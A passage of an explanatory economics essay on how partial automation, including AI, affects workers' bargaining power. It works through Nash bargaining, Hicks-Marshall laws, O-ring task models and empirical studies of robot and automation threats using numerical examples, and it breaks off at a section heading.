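# The bargaining power of workers while their jobs are partly automated

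## What is bargaining power, and when is work partly automated?

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by not agreeing. Workers have some of it whenever their employer would lose output or money if they refused to work. Machines change the size of that loss, and when they can do only part of a job, it is not obvious whether they increase or reduce it. A machine that does half of a job may make the other half indispensable, because the employer can sell nothing until a person finishes the work, and expensive equipment stands idle whenever that person stays home. The same machine may instead be a sign that the other half will be automated next, and a worker who could soon lose the job is in a weak position to demand higher pay. Both can happen to different workers in the same firm in the same year.

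### Work that people and machines share

The partial automation window is the period in which machines do some of the work in a job or industry and the employer still needs people for the rest. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) models this period formally, using a framework adapted from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The model orders all the tasks in production, starting with those where people have the least advantage over machines. Machines do every task up to a threshold, and people do every task above it. The threshold is either the last task that machines are technically able to do or the last one that they do more cheaply than a person at the going wage, whichever comes first.

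For people above the line, the effect of a higher wage depends on whether cost or technology limits automation. If cost is the limit, a higher wage moves the threshold up and makes more tasks worth automating. If the limit is technology, higher pay has no such effect until the technology improves. New tasks also keep appearing at the far end of Jacobo's line, where people have the advantage, so work stays partly automated as long as new tasks appear about as fast as machines take over old ones.

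The line of tasks doesn't show how much the rest of the work depends on each one. In an imaginary warehouse, robots fetch and pack the goods, but people still load the trucks because the parcels come in awkward shapes. Loading is a bottleneck task, which means that machines cannot yet do it well and the rest of the output is worth little without it. If the only task left to people were tying ribbons on gift orders, it would not be a bottleneck, because the warehouse could ship without ribbons for months.

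The loaders are the warehouse's remaining workers, whom the employer still needs after some automation. Suppose a few people still pack glassware by hand, and the firm is testing a robot gripper for that job. These packers are threatened workers, whom a machine could soon replace. The people who used to fetch goods from the shelves are displaced workers, who have already lost the work. A loader can become a threatened worker as soon as a better robot comes on the market. A displaced worker has no labour left to withhold from that employer. Whether "the workers" gained from the robots therefore depends on which group is meant, and a deal that suits the loaders may do nothing for the other two.

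### Dividing the surplus

The labour-law scholar Estlund argued in *Losing Leverage* (2023) that workers' leverage depends largely on how much their departure would harm the employer and the workers themselves. Bargaining theory describes this with three quantities. The surplus is what the two sides produce together beyond what they would have without an agreement. Disagreement income is what each side receives during a dispute, such as strike pay for the workers or, for the employer, the profit from a plant that managers keep running. An outside option is what each side gets by ending the relationship for good: another job for the worker, another worker or a machine for the employer.

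The standard rule for dividing a surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, named the negotiation between an employer and a union as one of its uses. He asked what settlement two rational bargainers should expect if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and he laid down three conditions. They do not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. Striking out deals that they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice. And if their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Only one settlement meets all three conditions, the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Where both sides simply count money, each ends up with the same money gain, which gives a short formula for the wage:

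wage = worker's disagreement income + ½ × surplus

Suppose a worker and an employer together produce output worth 100 a week. During a dispute, the worker would have 40 a week and the employer nothing, so the surplus from agreeing is 100 − 40 = 60. Each side gains half of the surplus, so the wage is 40 + 30 = 70 and the employer keeps 30. The product of the two gains is 30 × 30 = 900. At a wage of 60 or 80, it would be 20 × 40 = 800.

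The wage depends on what each side would receive during a strike. If strike pay were 20 instead of 40, the surplus would be 80 and the wage 60. If strike pay stayed at 40 but managers could earn the employer 20 a week during the stoppage, the surplus would shrink to 40 and the wage would again be 60. A machine that keeps running through a strike lowers the wage in the same way, by earning the employer money during the stoppage. No strike has to happen, since the two sides immediately settle on the wage that the threat of one implies.

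Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a second way to derive the equal split. The two sides take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If the offers follow one another quickly and the two sides are equally patient, they share the surplus equally. If one side is more patient, it gets more. Workers who discount the future at twice their employer's rate would get a third of the surplus, and the wage in the example would be 60. Equal shares are therefore a convenient baseline, but workers with rent or a mortgage due could easily be less patient than their employer and get less than half.

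Nash's model has a single no-agreement point, so it does not distinguish a strike from a resignation. Binmore and his co-authors separate the two, arguing that the right baseline in a wage dispute is what each side receives while the strike goes on, and that an outside option matters only if it is better than what the bargain would yield anyway. A worker paid 70 who could earn 60 elsewhere gains nothing by mentioning it, because both sides know the worker would lose 10 by leaving. If the outside offer is 75, the employer has to match it or lose the worker. Binmore and his co-authors acknowledge that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

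The baseline wage of 70 assumes that the worker's 40 would last as long as the dispute could, but strike funds run out. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, modelled that case. Suppose the workers in the example have strike pay of 40 for a limited time and could get a job elsewhere at 60. Once the fund is empty, they could hold out for only 50, half of the output, so they would take the other job. The employer can foresee this, so the wage they agree on at the start lies between 60 and 70, and is higher the longer the fund would last. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Barth's formula gives about 60.25 for a fund that lasts six months and about 65 for one that lasts fourteen years. These figures probably understate the effect of strike funds, because the model's agreement lasts forever and a few months' strike pay is tiny by comparison. But Cramton and Tracy (1994),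 in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, also found that the long-run threat largely determines the settlement. In their model, the union does not know how much the firm would be willing to pay, and the cost of a strike changes as the firm hires replacements, strikers find temporary jobs and stocks run down.

### Unions, strikes and contracts

A union is an organisation through which workers bargain as a group. It can threaten to withhold the whole group's work, whereas an employee who bargains alone can threaten to withhold only their own, and the employer can look for somebody willing to do it for less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 percent of US wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, half the 1983 rate. In the private sector, 5.9 percent did.

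A strike is a joint refusal to work, usually meant to win better terms. A strike replacement is someone the employer hires to do a striker's job. *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US federal agency for union matters, explains that an employer may not dismiss people for lawfully striking over pay or conditions but may replace them permanently. Permanently replaced strikers have no right to return at once, but if they offer unconditionally to come back and have not found an equivalent job, they have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up. An employer cannot permanently replace workers who strike against its unfair labour practices. The rule allowing permanent replacement dates from a 1938 Supreme Court opinion, and Estlund notes that it sets the United States apart from nearly all other advanced industrial democracies. In bargaining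 terms, a temporary replacement raises the employer's disagreement income, while a permanent one is an outside option.

A contract term is a provision in the agreement between a union and an employer that binds both while the agreement runs. A common one forbids strikes during that time, and the NLRB warns that an employer may dismiss workers who break it, unless they are protesting certain unfair labour practices. A union whose members are briefly indispensable in the middle of a contract may therefore be unable to strike lawfully until it expires. An automation clause is a contract term that forbids, limits, delays or sets a price on the use of a technology. In a buy-out deal, workers accept the technology in return for money, pensions or job guarantees.

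### What would count as evidence

Inferring bargaining power from who got the better deal is circular. As Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining*, it amounts to saying that negotiations are won by those who win. To avoid this, one has to ask separately what the employer stood to lose, and then whether the workers got more than they would have without the ability to refuse. Tactics can also improve the workers' deal without making the employer need them any more. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members to expect $2 when management is likely to offer $1.60. The leaders can then no longer settle for less even if they want to, which may itself win the higher figure.

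Pay is the most obvious measure of bargaining power, and the most important part here is rent, the pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Raw pay comparisons are a poor guide to rent. In 2025, median weekly earnings were $1,404 for full-time workers in unions and $1,174 for those outside them, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes these figures, cautions that the gap also reflects differences in occupation, industry, age, firm size and region.

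Job guarantees are worth most to threatened workers, but a guarantee can protect either the jobs themselves or only the people now in them. If it protects only the people, the employer can still shrink the workforce by not replacing those who retire. Severance is money paid to workers who lose their jobs. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites the contract that Las Vegas casino workers won in late 2023, which provides $2,000 in severance for each year worked. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000, or about fourteen weeks of the median full-time union member's earnings.

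Control over technology is harder to measure. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, collected contract terms from the United States, including some from the 1940s. Some of the earlier terms let a union block a technology altogether, but others are much weaker, and many only create a joint advisory committee. Among the terms that give the union rights over new technology, the most common is a right to advance notice, which was 165 days for one group of Marriott hotel workers. Notice gives a union time to organise but no power to refuse the technology. Kresge's later inventory, *Negotiating Tech* (2025), draws on more than 175 agreements from over 500 contracts reviewed, so such terms are not rare, but it doesn't show how well they work. In the survey of 1,634 union members behind Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting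 U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 percent reported at least one contract term on automated management or monitoring, and more than 40 percent were unsure what their contract contained. Those terms cover how software watches and directs workers, and a worker who has all of them can still lose the job to a machine. Weykamp (2026), in *Unions Seek AI Safeguards in Labor Talks*, reported that unions were giving priority to language against AI-related mass layoffs, but such demands are even weaker evidence of leverage until an employer agrees to them.

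Even pay can be misleading when the number of workers is changing. Suppose 100 people each earn 70 a week and could earn 50 elsewhere. The employer brings in machines and keeps 40 of the workers, who now earn 90 each. The other 60 find jobs that pay 50.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers still in the job | 100 | 40 |
| Weekly pay per worker | 70 | 90 |
| Total weekly pay from this employer | 7,000 | 3,600 |
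| Weekly earnings elsewhere of those who left | 0 | 3,000 |
| Combined weekly income of the original 100 | 7,000 | 6,600 |

Pay per worker has gone up by 29 percent, but the employer's total payments to the group have almost halved. The rent of each remaining worker has doubled, from 20 to 40, while the rent of the whole group has dropped from 2,000 to 1,600. Average pay can go up without anyone getting a rise, if machines take over the worst-paid jobs. In this example, the 40 workers who stayed did get a rise, worth 800 a week in total. The 60 who left are 1,200 a week worse off in total, so the gain of those who stayed would not cover their loss.

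## Why can partial automation strengthen the workers who remain?

The 40 workers who kept their jobs after automation got a rise of 20 a week. A real employer could respond to a demand for such a rise by cutting more jobs, so workers have to consider how many it would cut. Economists measure this with the wage elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employment falls when a group's pay rises by 1 percent. A 10 percent rise reduces the group's employment by about 3 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, and by about 20 percent if it is 2.

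### When a group can raise its pay

Economists have a standard list of what makes this elasticity high or low, the Hicks-Marshall laws, named after the British economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. UC Davis' *4A. Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand* gives the conditions for a high elasticity, and a group that wants a rise needs the reverse of each:

- The employer cannot easily use anything else in place of the workers.
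- Customers go on buying the product when its price goes up.
- The workers' pay is a small share of total costs.
- Other inputs, such as machines, are in inelastic supply, so they get more expensive when employers try to buy more of them.

Partial automation clearly helps the warehouse's loaders with the first condition, because they do what the robots cannot. Its effect on their share of costs is less obvious. The loaders account for a smaller share of the warehouse's costs than the whole workforce used to, but their own share has risen if the robots cost less than the workers they replaced.

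A small share sounds like an unmixed blessing. The pay of 250 port watchmen, say, is a tiny part of what it costs to move cargo, so even a large rise would hardly change the price. Hicks showed that this reasoning is incomplete. His formula, which Chirinko and Mallick (2011), in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*, trace to his book *The Theory of Wages* (1932), appears in simplified form in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare:

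elasticity = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here, s is the workers' share of costs, σ measures how easily the employer can substitute other inputs for them, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the product. The σ term covers jobs lost because the employer switches to other inputs, and the η term covers jobs lost because the product becomes more expensive and customers buy less of it. The formula takes the price of other inputs as fixed, so it leaves out the condition about their supply.

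Suppose η is 1. The elasticity then depends on the other two quantities as follows:

| | Pay is 50% of costs | Pay is 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace (σ = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Easy to replace (σ = 2) | 1.50 | 1.90 |

Making up a smaller share of costs helps workers who are hard to replace and hurts those who are easy to replace. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, gives the general rule that a small share lowers the elasticity of demand for their labor only if η is larger than σ, meaning customers can give up the product more easily than the employer can replace the workers. A small share would therefore help the loaders but hurt the glass packers once the robot gripper works.

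*Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs* (2025) puts the typical elasticity of demand at about 1, but much lower for some skilled groups, such as airline pilots. Pilots are hard to replace with equipment, and their salaries are a small part of an airline's costs.

### Why the last tasks can become more valuable

The Hicks-Marshall laws describe how far a group can push up its pay before it loses many jobs, but they do not explain why a task should become more valuable when machines take over the tasks around it. Economists usually explain this with a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) restates the model with a firm's output equal to its workers' outputs multiplied together. One worker's very poor output can therefore ruin everything,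 and an improvement in one worker's output is worth more when the others' outputs are good. For example, raising one worker's output from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the firm's output if the other workers' outputs multiply to 0.5, and 0.09 if they multiply to 0.9.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

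*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the multiplication to the qualities of the tasks within a single job and adds a second effect, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

Suppose a job has four tasks. The quality of each task the worker does equals the share of their time they spend on it, and a machine does any task at a quality of 0.25. The worker does best by dividing their time equally among the tasks that haven't been automated.

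| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output | Relative to no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 4 | none left | 1/256 | 1 |

The machine and the worker both do the first task at a quality of 0.25, so all of the gain from automating it comes from the worker's extra time for the other three. Automating the third task gains nothing, because the machine halves the quality of that task while the worker's full attention doubles the quality of the last one. Automating the fourth causes a large loss, because the machine replaces someone working at a quality of 1 who has no other task to spend the time on.

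The machine quality needed for automation to raise output works out to about 0.11 for the first task, 0.15 for the second, 0.25 for the third and 1 for the last. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 440*, quotes Gans and Goldfarb on this "rising 'barrier'" to automating the last tasks, which people have so much time for and do so well that a mediocre machine is no longer an improvement. Automating the last task would also save the employer a wage, so it might settle for a machine somewhat worse than the person.

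Automation can also come in jumps. Suppose the original output is worth 100 a week and each machine costs 145 a week. The first machine adds only 137, so buying it alone loses money. Two machines together add 300 and cost 290, so the firm buys both or neither. Gans and Goldfarb reach the same conclusion in general terms. A job could therefore stay the same for years while machines improve, then lose half of its tasks at once.

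With three tasks automated, output is worth 400 a week. Suppose, as before, that the worker has 40 a week during a dispute. If no machine can do the last task, the employer produces nothing then, and Nash's rule gives a wage of 40 + ½ × 360 = 220, up from 70 before automation. The cost of the machines does not change the wage if the employer also has to pay for them during a stoppage. If leasing all three machines costs 100 a week, the employer still keeps 80 after paying the wage and the lease, up from 30 before automation.

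Now let a machine that can do the last task improve, while the other three machines stay as they are and the employer can switch the new one on during a dispute:

| Machine's quality on the last task | Output without the worker | Worker's contribution | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do it | 0 | 400 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 300 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 40 | 40 |

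The worker is equally good at the job in the top and bottom rows. But at a machine quality of 0.75 the wage is back at its pre-automation level, at 0.9 there is no surplus left to share, and if the machine became perfect the worker would contribute nothing.

AI systems tend to improve at many tasks together, so the two effects compete. If the machine's quality on all four tasks rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the worker's contribution grows from 300 to 1,600, because better machines on the first three tasks make the last one matter more. The contribution peaks at 2,700, when quality reaches 0.75, and falls to about 250 at 0.99. The worker's position therefore improves for most of the way and then collapses, and the timing depends on how long the last task remains hard to automate. Gans (2026) also warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the firm's outside option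 improves even though the worker's contribution may still be growing.

Gans was responding to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if 90 percent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 percent. That may be right for each lawyer a firm keeps, but the number it keeps depends on demand. If better and cheaper legal work brings in many more clients, the firm may need all its lawyers. Otherwise, a few lawyers can do all the remaining 10 percent. Gans and Goldfarb's own example, as Clark reports it, is the bank teller. Cash machines took over counting money, but teller employment did not collapse, because tellers moved on to serving customers. This is decent evidence that a job can survive the loss of a central task, but it doesn't show that tellers got better pay.

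The focus mechanism also depends on people being able to drop a task without getting worse at the others. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For example, a junior lawyer who never reads the documents may become a poor strategist. In the model, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few has little or no effect on output.

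*Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) adds a condition based on information rather than skill. In its model, workers know which tasks they prefer and the firm does not. Automating a task reduces the surplus that workers generate if this gap in knowledge is small, but can increase it if the gap is large.

### Who else could do the job?

Doing a very valuable bottleneck task does not guarantee good pay. The warehouse needs somebody to load the trucks, but not any particular person. Suppose a stranger could do the last of the four tasks just as well and would accept 50 a week. The employer could then keep 350 of the 400 by hiring the stranger, compared with 180 if it paid 220, so the wage is 50. Workers share in the value of a bottleneck only if other people cannot easily take their jobs. A union can make them harder to replace by getting everyone to refuse low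 pay together. Without a union, how easily they can be replaced depends mostly on how many people have the skill.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower the number of people qualified for a job, depending on which tasks it takes over. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, and that experts can do simple tasks but non-experts can't do expert ones. If software takes over the simple tasks, the job becomes more demanding on average, so fewer people are qualified and pay goes up. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people are qualified, and newcomers push down the pay of existing workers.

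Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that both had plenty of routine work for computers to absorb. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks, such as flagging items priced below a government support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened next:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
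|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 US occupations, comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion of how much expertise a task required, they counted rare words specific to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as a sign of expertise in its description. Pay rose in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in those that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. Employment fell where these changes raised pay and grew where they lowered it. Separately, a drop in the number of tasks reduced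 employment in an occupation but did not itself lower pay.

Autor and Thompson also checked whether routine work explained the pattern. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if computers had removed all of its 1977 routine tasks, and the calculated changes predicted the later changes in pay.

This is the best evidence that automation can raise the pay of remaining workers, but it does not show that they gained bargaining power. The figures are averages for whoever held the job in each year, so part of the 39 percent may come from less skilled clerks leaving. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge a plausible alternative to a shortage of qualified people, which is that accounting jobs disappeared because employers had all the bookkeeping they needed. And if every employer pays more for a scarce skill, the extra pay is not rent, because the clerk could earn it elsewhere.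 Scarcity does help workers in a dispute, because an employer will struggle to replace people whom every other firm also wants. None of this helped the people who would have held the half million accounting jobs that no longer existed by 2018.

Even among workers who already have the job, some may gain while others lose. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated how skilled US workers are at different kinds of task and then simulated the automation of information-processing work by language models. In the simulation, people in the most exposed office jobs who were especially good at processing information left and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers, whom the information-processing part of the job had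 previously kept out. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so their estimates leave out any downward pressure on pay from those newcomers, which is what hurts existing workers in Autor and Thompson's model.

The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells workforce assessments, describes Anthropic's January 2026 analysis of how people use its Claude models. In that analysis, AI disproportionately handled tasks that call for more education. Technical writers, for example, would lose the task of analyzing what needs revising, which is associated with 18.7 years of education, and keep the task of drawing sketches, which is associated with 13.6. If that is typical, many office workers are closer to the inventory clerks than to the accounting clerks. But years of education are only a rough proxy for expertise, and using AI for a task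 doesn't necessarily remove it from the job, so I would not use this analysis to forecast wages.

### Higher pay without more leverage

Pay can also rise after automation for a reason unrelated to scarcity or the ability to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another, each seeing whether the previous person did the work. The employer sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays only if it does. In a team of people, when one person slacks, the next sees it and slacks too, and so on down the line. The first worker therefore has a lot to lose by slacking and will work for relatively little, while the last worker, whose slacking discourages nobody else, needs the highest pay.

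An AI always does its task, even if workers before it slack. This breaks the chain reaction, so slacking by those workers does less damage and tempts them more, and the employer has to pay them more to prevent it. Cheng and colleagues find that the employer does best by randomly placing the AI first or last, and never in the middle, where it would interrupt the flow of information.

The formulas give the following results for three workers if doing the task costs each of them the equivalent of 100 and a neglected task still succeeds half the time. The net gain is pay minus that cost, averaged over all projects, including those on which the AI replaces the worker.

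| Place in the sequence | Pay without AI | Pay with AI | Chance that AI takes the place | Net gain without AI | Net gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114 | 133 | 45% | 14 | 18 |
| Middle | 133 | 163 | 0% | 33 | 63 |
| Last | 200 | 200 | 55% | 100 | 45 |

No worker's rate of pay falls, and two of the three get a rise, but the team as a whole is worse off by 21 per project. In this model, the middle worker always gains, the last worker always loses, and the first may gain or lose.

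Cheng and colleagues also let the employer assign part of each worker's task to the AI. The employer never chose to, because the AI's share of the work would hide some of the workers' slacking. Their workers, unlike Gans and Goldfarb's, have no other task they could do better with the time saved.

In this model, the employer sets the lowest pay that keeps everyone working, without any bargaining. The first two workers get more because their effort has become harder to secure, and threatening to leave would not raise their pay further.

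## Why can the threat of a machine lower pay before it arrives?

A machine that could do a worker's whole job can lower pay even if the employer never uses it, because it gives the employer an alternative to the worker. In the baseline example, the two sides produce 100 a week together, the worker has 40 a week during a dispute, and the wage is 70. Suppose the employer now gets a machine that does the job badly and would earn a profit of 30 a week. Replacing the worker for good would be wasteful, because the two sides' combined income would fall from 100 to 70, with 30 for the employer and 40 for the worker. But if the employer can run the machine during a strike, the surplus from agreeing falls from 60 to 30, and the wage falls to 55, which is the worker's 40 plus half the surplus. The employer's income rises from 30 to 45, although the worker is as productive as before and the machine stands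 idle.

An idle machine can therefore be a good investment. The employer in this example would pay up to 15 a week to keep one on standby. Cramton and Tracy mention other ways a firm can prepare for a dispute, such as stockpiling 30 days' output before a strike deadline or agreeing with competitors to help each other.

### During the dispute, or instead of the worker?

The wage of 55 assumes that the employer can run the machine while still negotiating. If using the machine means permanently ending the relationship with the worker, the machine is an outside option, and the rule from the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues applies to the employer as it does to a worker with another job offer. At a wage of 70 the employer already receives 30, so the machine affects the wage only if it would earn the employer more than 30. In that case, the employer must receive as much as the machine would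 earn, and the worker gets the rest.

| Employer's weekly profit from the machine alone | Wage if the machine can run during a dispute | Wage if it can only replace the worker for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 62.50 | 70 |
| 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 45 | 47.50 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |

Under the first rule, the worker's pay falls by 5 for every extra 10 the employer could earn from the machine. Under the second, pay stays the same until the employer could earn 30 from the machine, then falls by the full 10 for each extra 10. At 60 there is nothing left to share, and above 60 the employer does better with the machine than with any wage the worker would accept.

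The first rule fits a machine that is ready now, such as software that managers can switch on the morning a strike begins. A machine that takes a year to install usually fits the second rule, because it earns nothing during an ordinary strike and an employer that orders one has normally decided to do without the worker. The wait also makes the machine worth less to the employer. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a profit of 45 a week that starts in a year is worth about 43 a week starting now, so the wage would be about 57 instead of 55.

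A long installation protects workers much less if the employer can install the machine during a dispute and then resume bargaining with the same people. As with a strike fund that runs out, both sides can foresee that in a dispute the employer would have nothing for a year and 30 a week after that, so the wage they agree on today lies between 70 and 55. If the agreement lasts forever and the discount rate is again 5 percent, the wage is about 55.70. Under a contract of only a year or two, the time before the machine arrives would affect the wage much more.

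Talks can also collapse against both sides' wishes, for instance because a big customer cancels. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, treated this risk as a second reason to settle, alongside impatience. The later survey combines the two. Its baseline includes what each side would have after a collapse, and gives this more weight the likelier a collapse is. Suppose a collapse would leave the employer with the machine's 30 a week and the worker with 40, and both sides discount the future at 5 percent a year. If a dispute has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year, the machine counts at half its value and the wage is 62.50. At 20 percent, it counts at four fifths of its value and the wage is 58. So a machine that the employer would never choose over the worker can still lower the wage considerably, as long as both sides fear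 that a collapse might leave the employer with it.

The outside-option rule also depends on the assumption that a party can walk out only after refusing an offer from the other side. The survey cites work by Avner Shaked on bargainers who can leave as soon as the other side refuses their own offer, as on a telephone call. The model then has more than one possible outcome, because an ultimatum may or may not be credible. An employer that can truthfully say "accept this or we sign the order today" may therefore get more than the table shows.

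### When automation raises the wage

The bottleneck effect raises pay because machines make the worker's remaining task more valuable, while a machine that can do that task as well lowers it. Much new technology does some of both, and Nash's rule shows which effect is larger. For a machine that can run during a dispute, the wage formula can be rearranged as follows:

wage = ½ × (joint output + worker's disagreement income − employer's disagreement income)

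If the worker's disagreement income stays the same, the wage goes up only if automation adds more to joint output than to what the employer could earn without the worker. Suppose new equipment raises joint output from 100 to 160:

| Employer's profit without the worker | Surplus | Wage | Employer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 85 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| 120 | 0 | 40 | 120 |

Joint output is 60 higher than before in every row. In the first row, the employer's fallback has improved by half as much, and the wage rises by 15. In the second, the fallback has improved by as much as output, so the wage stays at 70 and the employer gets the entire gain. In the third, the worker loses 30 a week even though joint output has risen.

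The employer's interests differ from the worker's here, which could affect which machines the employer buys. If two machines cost the same, the employer should buy the one that gives it more, even if that machine is less productive. A machine that raises joint output to 160 but earns only 30 without the worker gives the employer 75, while one that raises joint output to only 130 but earns 90 without the worker gives the employer 90.

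If the machine can only replace the worker permanently, the condition is easier to meet. With joint output at 160 and no machine good enough to matter, the wage would be 100 and the employer would keep 60. A machine that earns 30 or 60 alone leaves that wage unchanged. A machine that earns 120 alone lowers it to 40, as before. The wage falls below the original 70 only if the machine alone can earn more than 90.

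Both calculations hold the worker's own alternatives fixed, but if many employers buy the same machine, temporary work during a strike may become harder to find. If that lowered the worker's disagreement income from 40 to 30, the wage would fall by another 5 under the first rule.

### Looking for a machine that nobody bought

The threat of a machine can lower pay even if the employer never buys one, which makes the effect hard to see in data. At a wage of 55, the employer in the baseline example earns 45, more than the 30 it would earn with the machine, so it has no reason to replace the worker. Records of robot purchases would therefore not show the effect. Researchers instead have to estimate which workers a machine could replace and check whether they earn less than otherwise similar workers.

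The unpublished study *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined a large US household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. It found that the threat of automation lowered wages even when employers did not adopt the machines, and that it reduced how much workers' pay grew with experience in an occupation. The index is the weak point, because jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, or their employers may have been losing customers for other reasons. Either would hold down pay without any threat from a machine.

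Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger. The bargaining model predicts this for a machine that can run during a dispute. Workers who get two thirds of the surplus would see their wage fall from 80 to 60 when the machine's 30 enters the baseline, while workers who get one third would see theirs fall from 60 to 50. The stronger group loses twice as much because its share of the surplus is twice as large, though it still earns more afterwards. By the same logic, workers who earn no more than they could get elsewhere have no rent to lose.

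*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) models a business cycle in which employers have to search for workers and can automate instead. Workers can normally demand more in a boom, but in this model the threat of automation grows too, so wages rise less than they otherwise would and unemployment swings more. Leduc and Liu find that this helps to explain why unemployment and vacancies vary so much more than real wages. This is indirect evidence at best, since economists have many other explanations for sluggish wages. The model also implies that looking for pay cuts may miss the effect of the threat, which can hold back a rise that workers would otherwise have received.

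### What German robots did to workers' share

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, tried to measure employers' power more directly by estimating the wage markdown at German manufacturing plants between 1997 and 2018. The markdown is the revenue an additional worker brings in divided by that worker's wage. It averaged 1.27, so workers received 79 cents of each additional euro they generated. Byambasuren then estimated how many car-industry robots each district was exposed to, based on which industries employed its workers. To separate advances in technology from local conditions, Byambasuren used the spread of robots in six other European countries to predict exposure in Germany.

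Across all workers, the estimated effect of robots on the markdown was practically zero. A clear effect appeared only for routine workers in East German districts with below-median union coverage. For them, each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by 0.05. From the national average markdown for routine workers, an increase of that size would reduce their share of each additional euro from about 77 cents to about 75. In districts with higher coverage, the estimates were roughly a tenth as large and not statistically significant.

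This result could be due to chance. Byambasuren divided workers into twelve groups by region, union coverage and type of task. If robots had no effect anywhere, twelve independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one apparent effect about 46 percent of the time. Foreign robots also predict German ones less reliably in the districts where the effect appears, and one check, which adds robots from other industries, makes the estimate too imprecise to rule out chance. A higher markdown also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, because it rises if workers become more productive and their wages stay the same. Byambasuren found no clear fall in the wages of these same routine workers.

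The comparison between groups also doesn't fit a simple account in which the threat of replacement lowers pay. Routine workers, whom robots can most easily replace, received a larger share of what they generated than other workers did. People in non-routine manual jobs received only about 50 cents of each additional euro they generated. Whatever effect robots had on routine workers' position, other factors clearly matter more for the general level of employers' power.

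Arnoud found the threat more damaging where unions are strong, but Byambasuren found the opposite. Differences in how the two countries bargain may explain part of the disagreement. German unions usually negotiate pay for a whole industry in a region, so the prospect of automation at one plant has little effect on the negotiated wage. A US union that bargains with one employer has to contend with that employer's alternatives to its workers. The studies also measure different outcomes, wages in one and workers' share of what they produce in the other, and a worker's wage can fall while their share stays the same.

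The threat might itself change how strong unions are. Byambasuren cites one finding that US workers who fear automation are more likely to say they would join a union, but another that the threat of moving jobs abroad reduced union membership in Denmark.

### Signs that pay can go the other way

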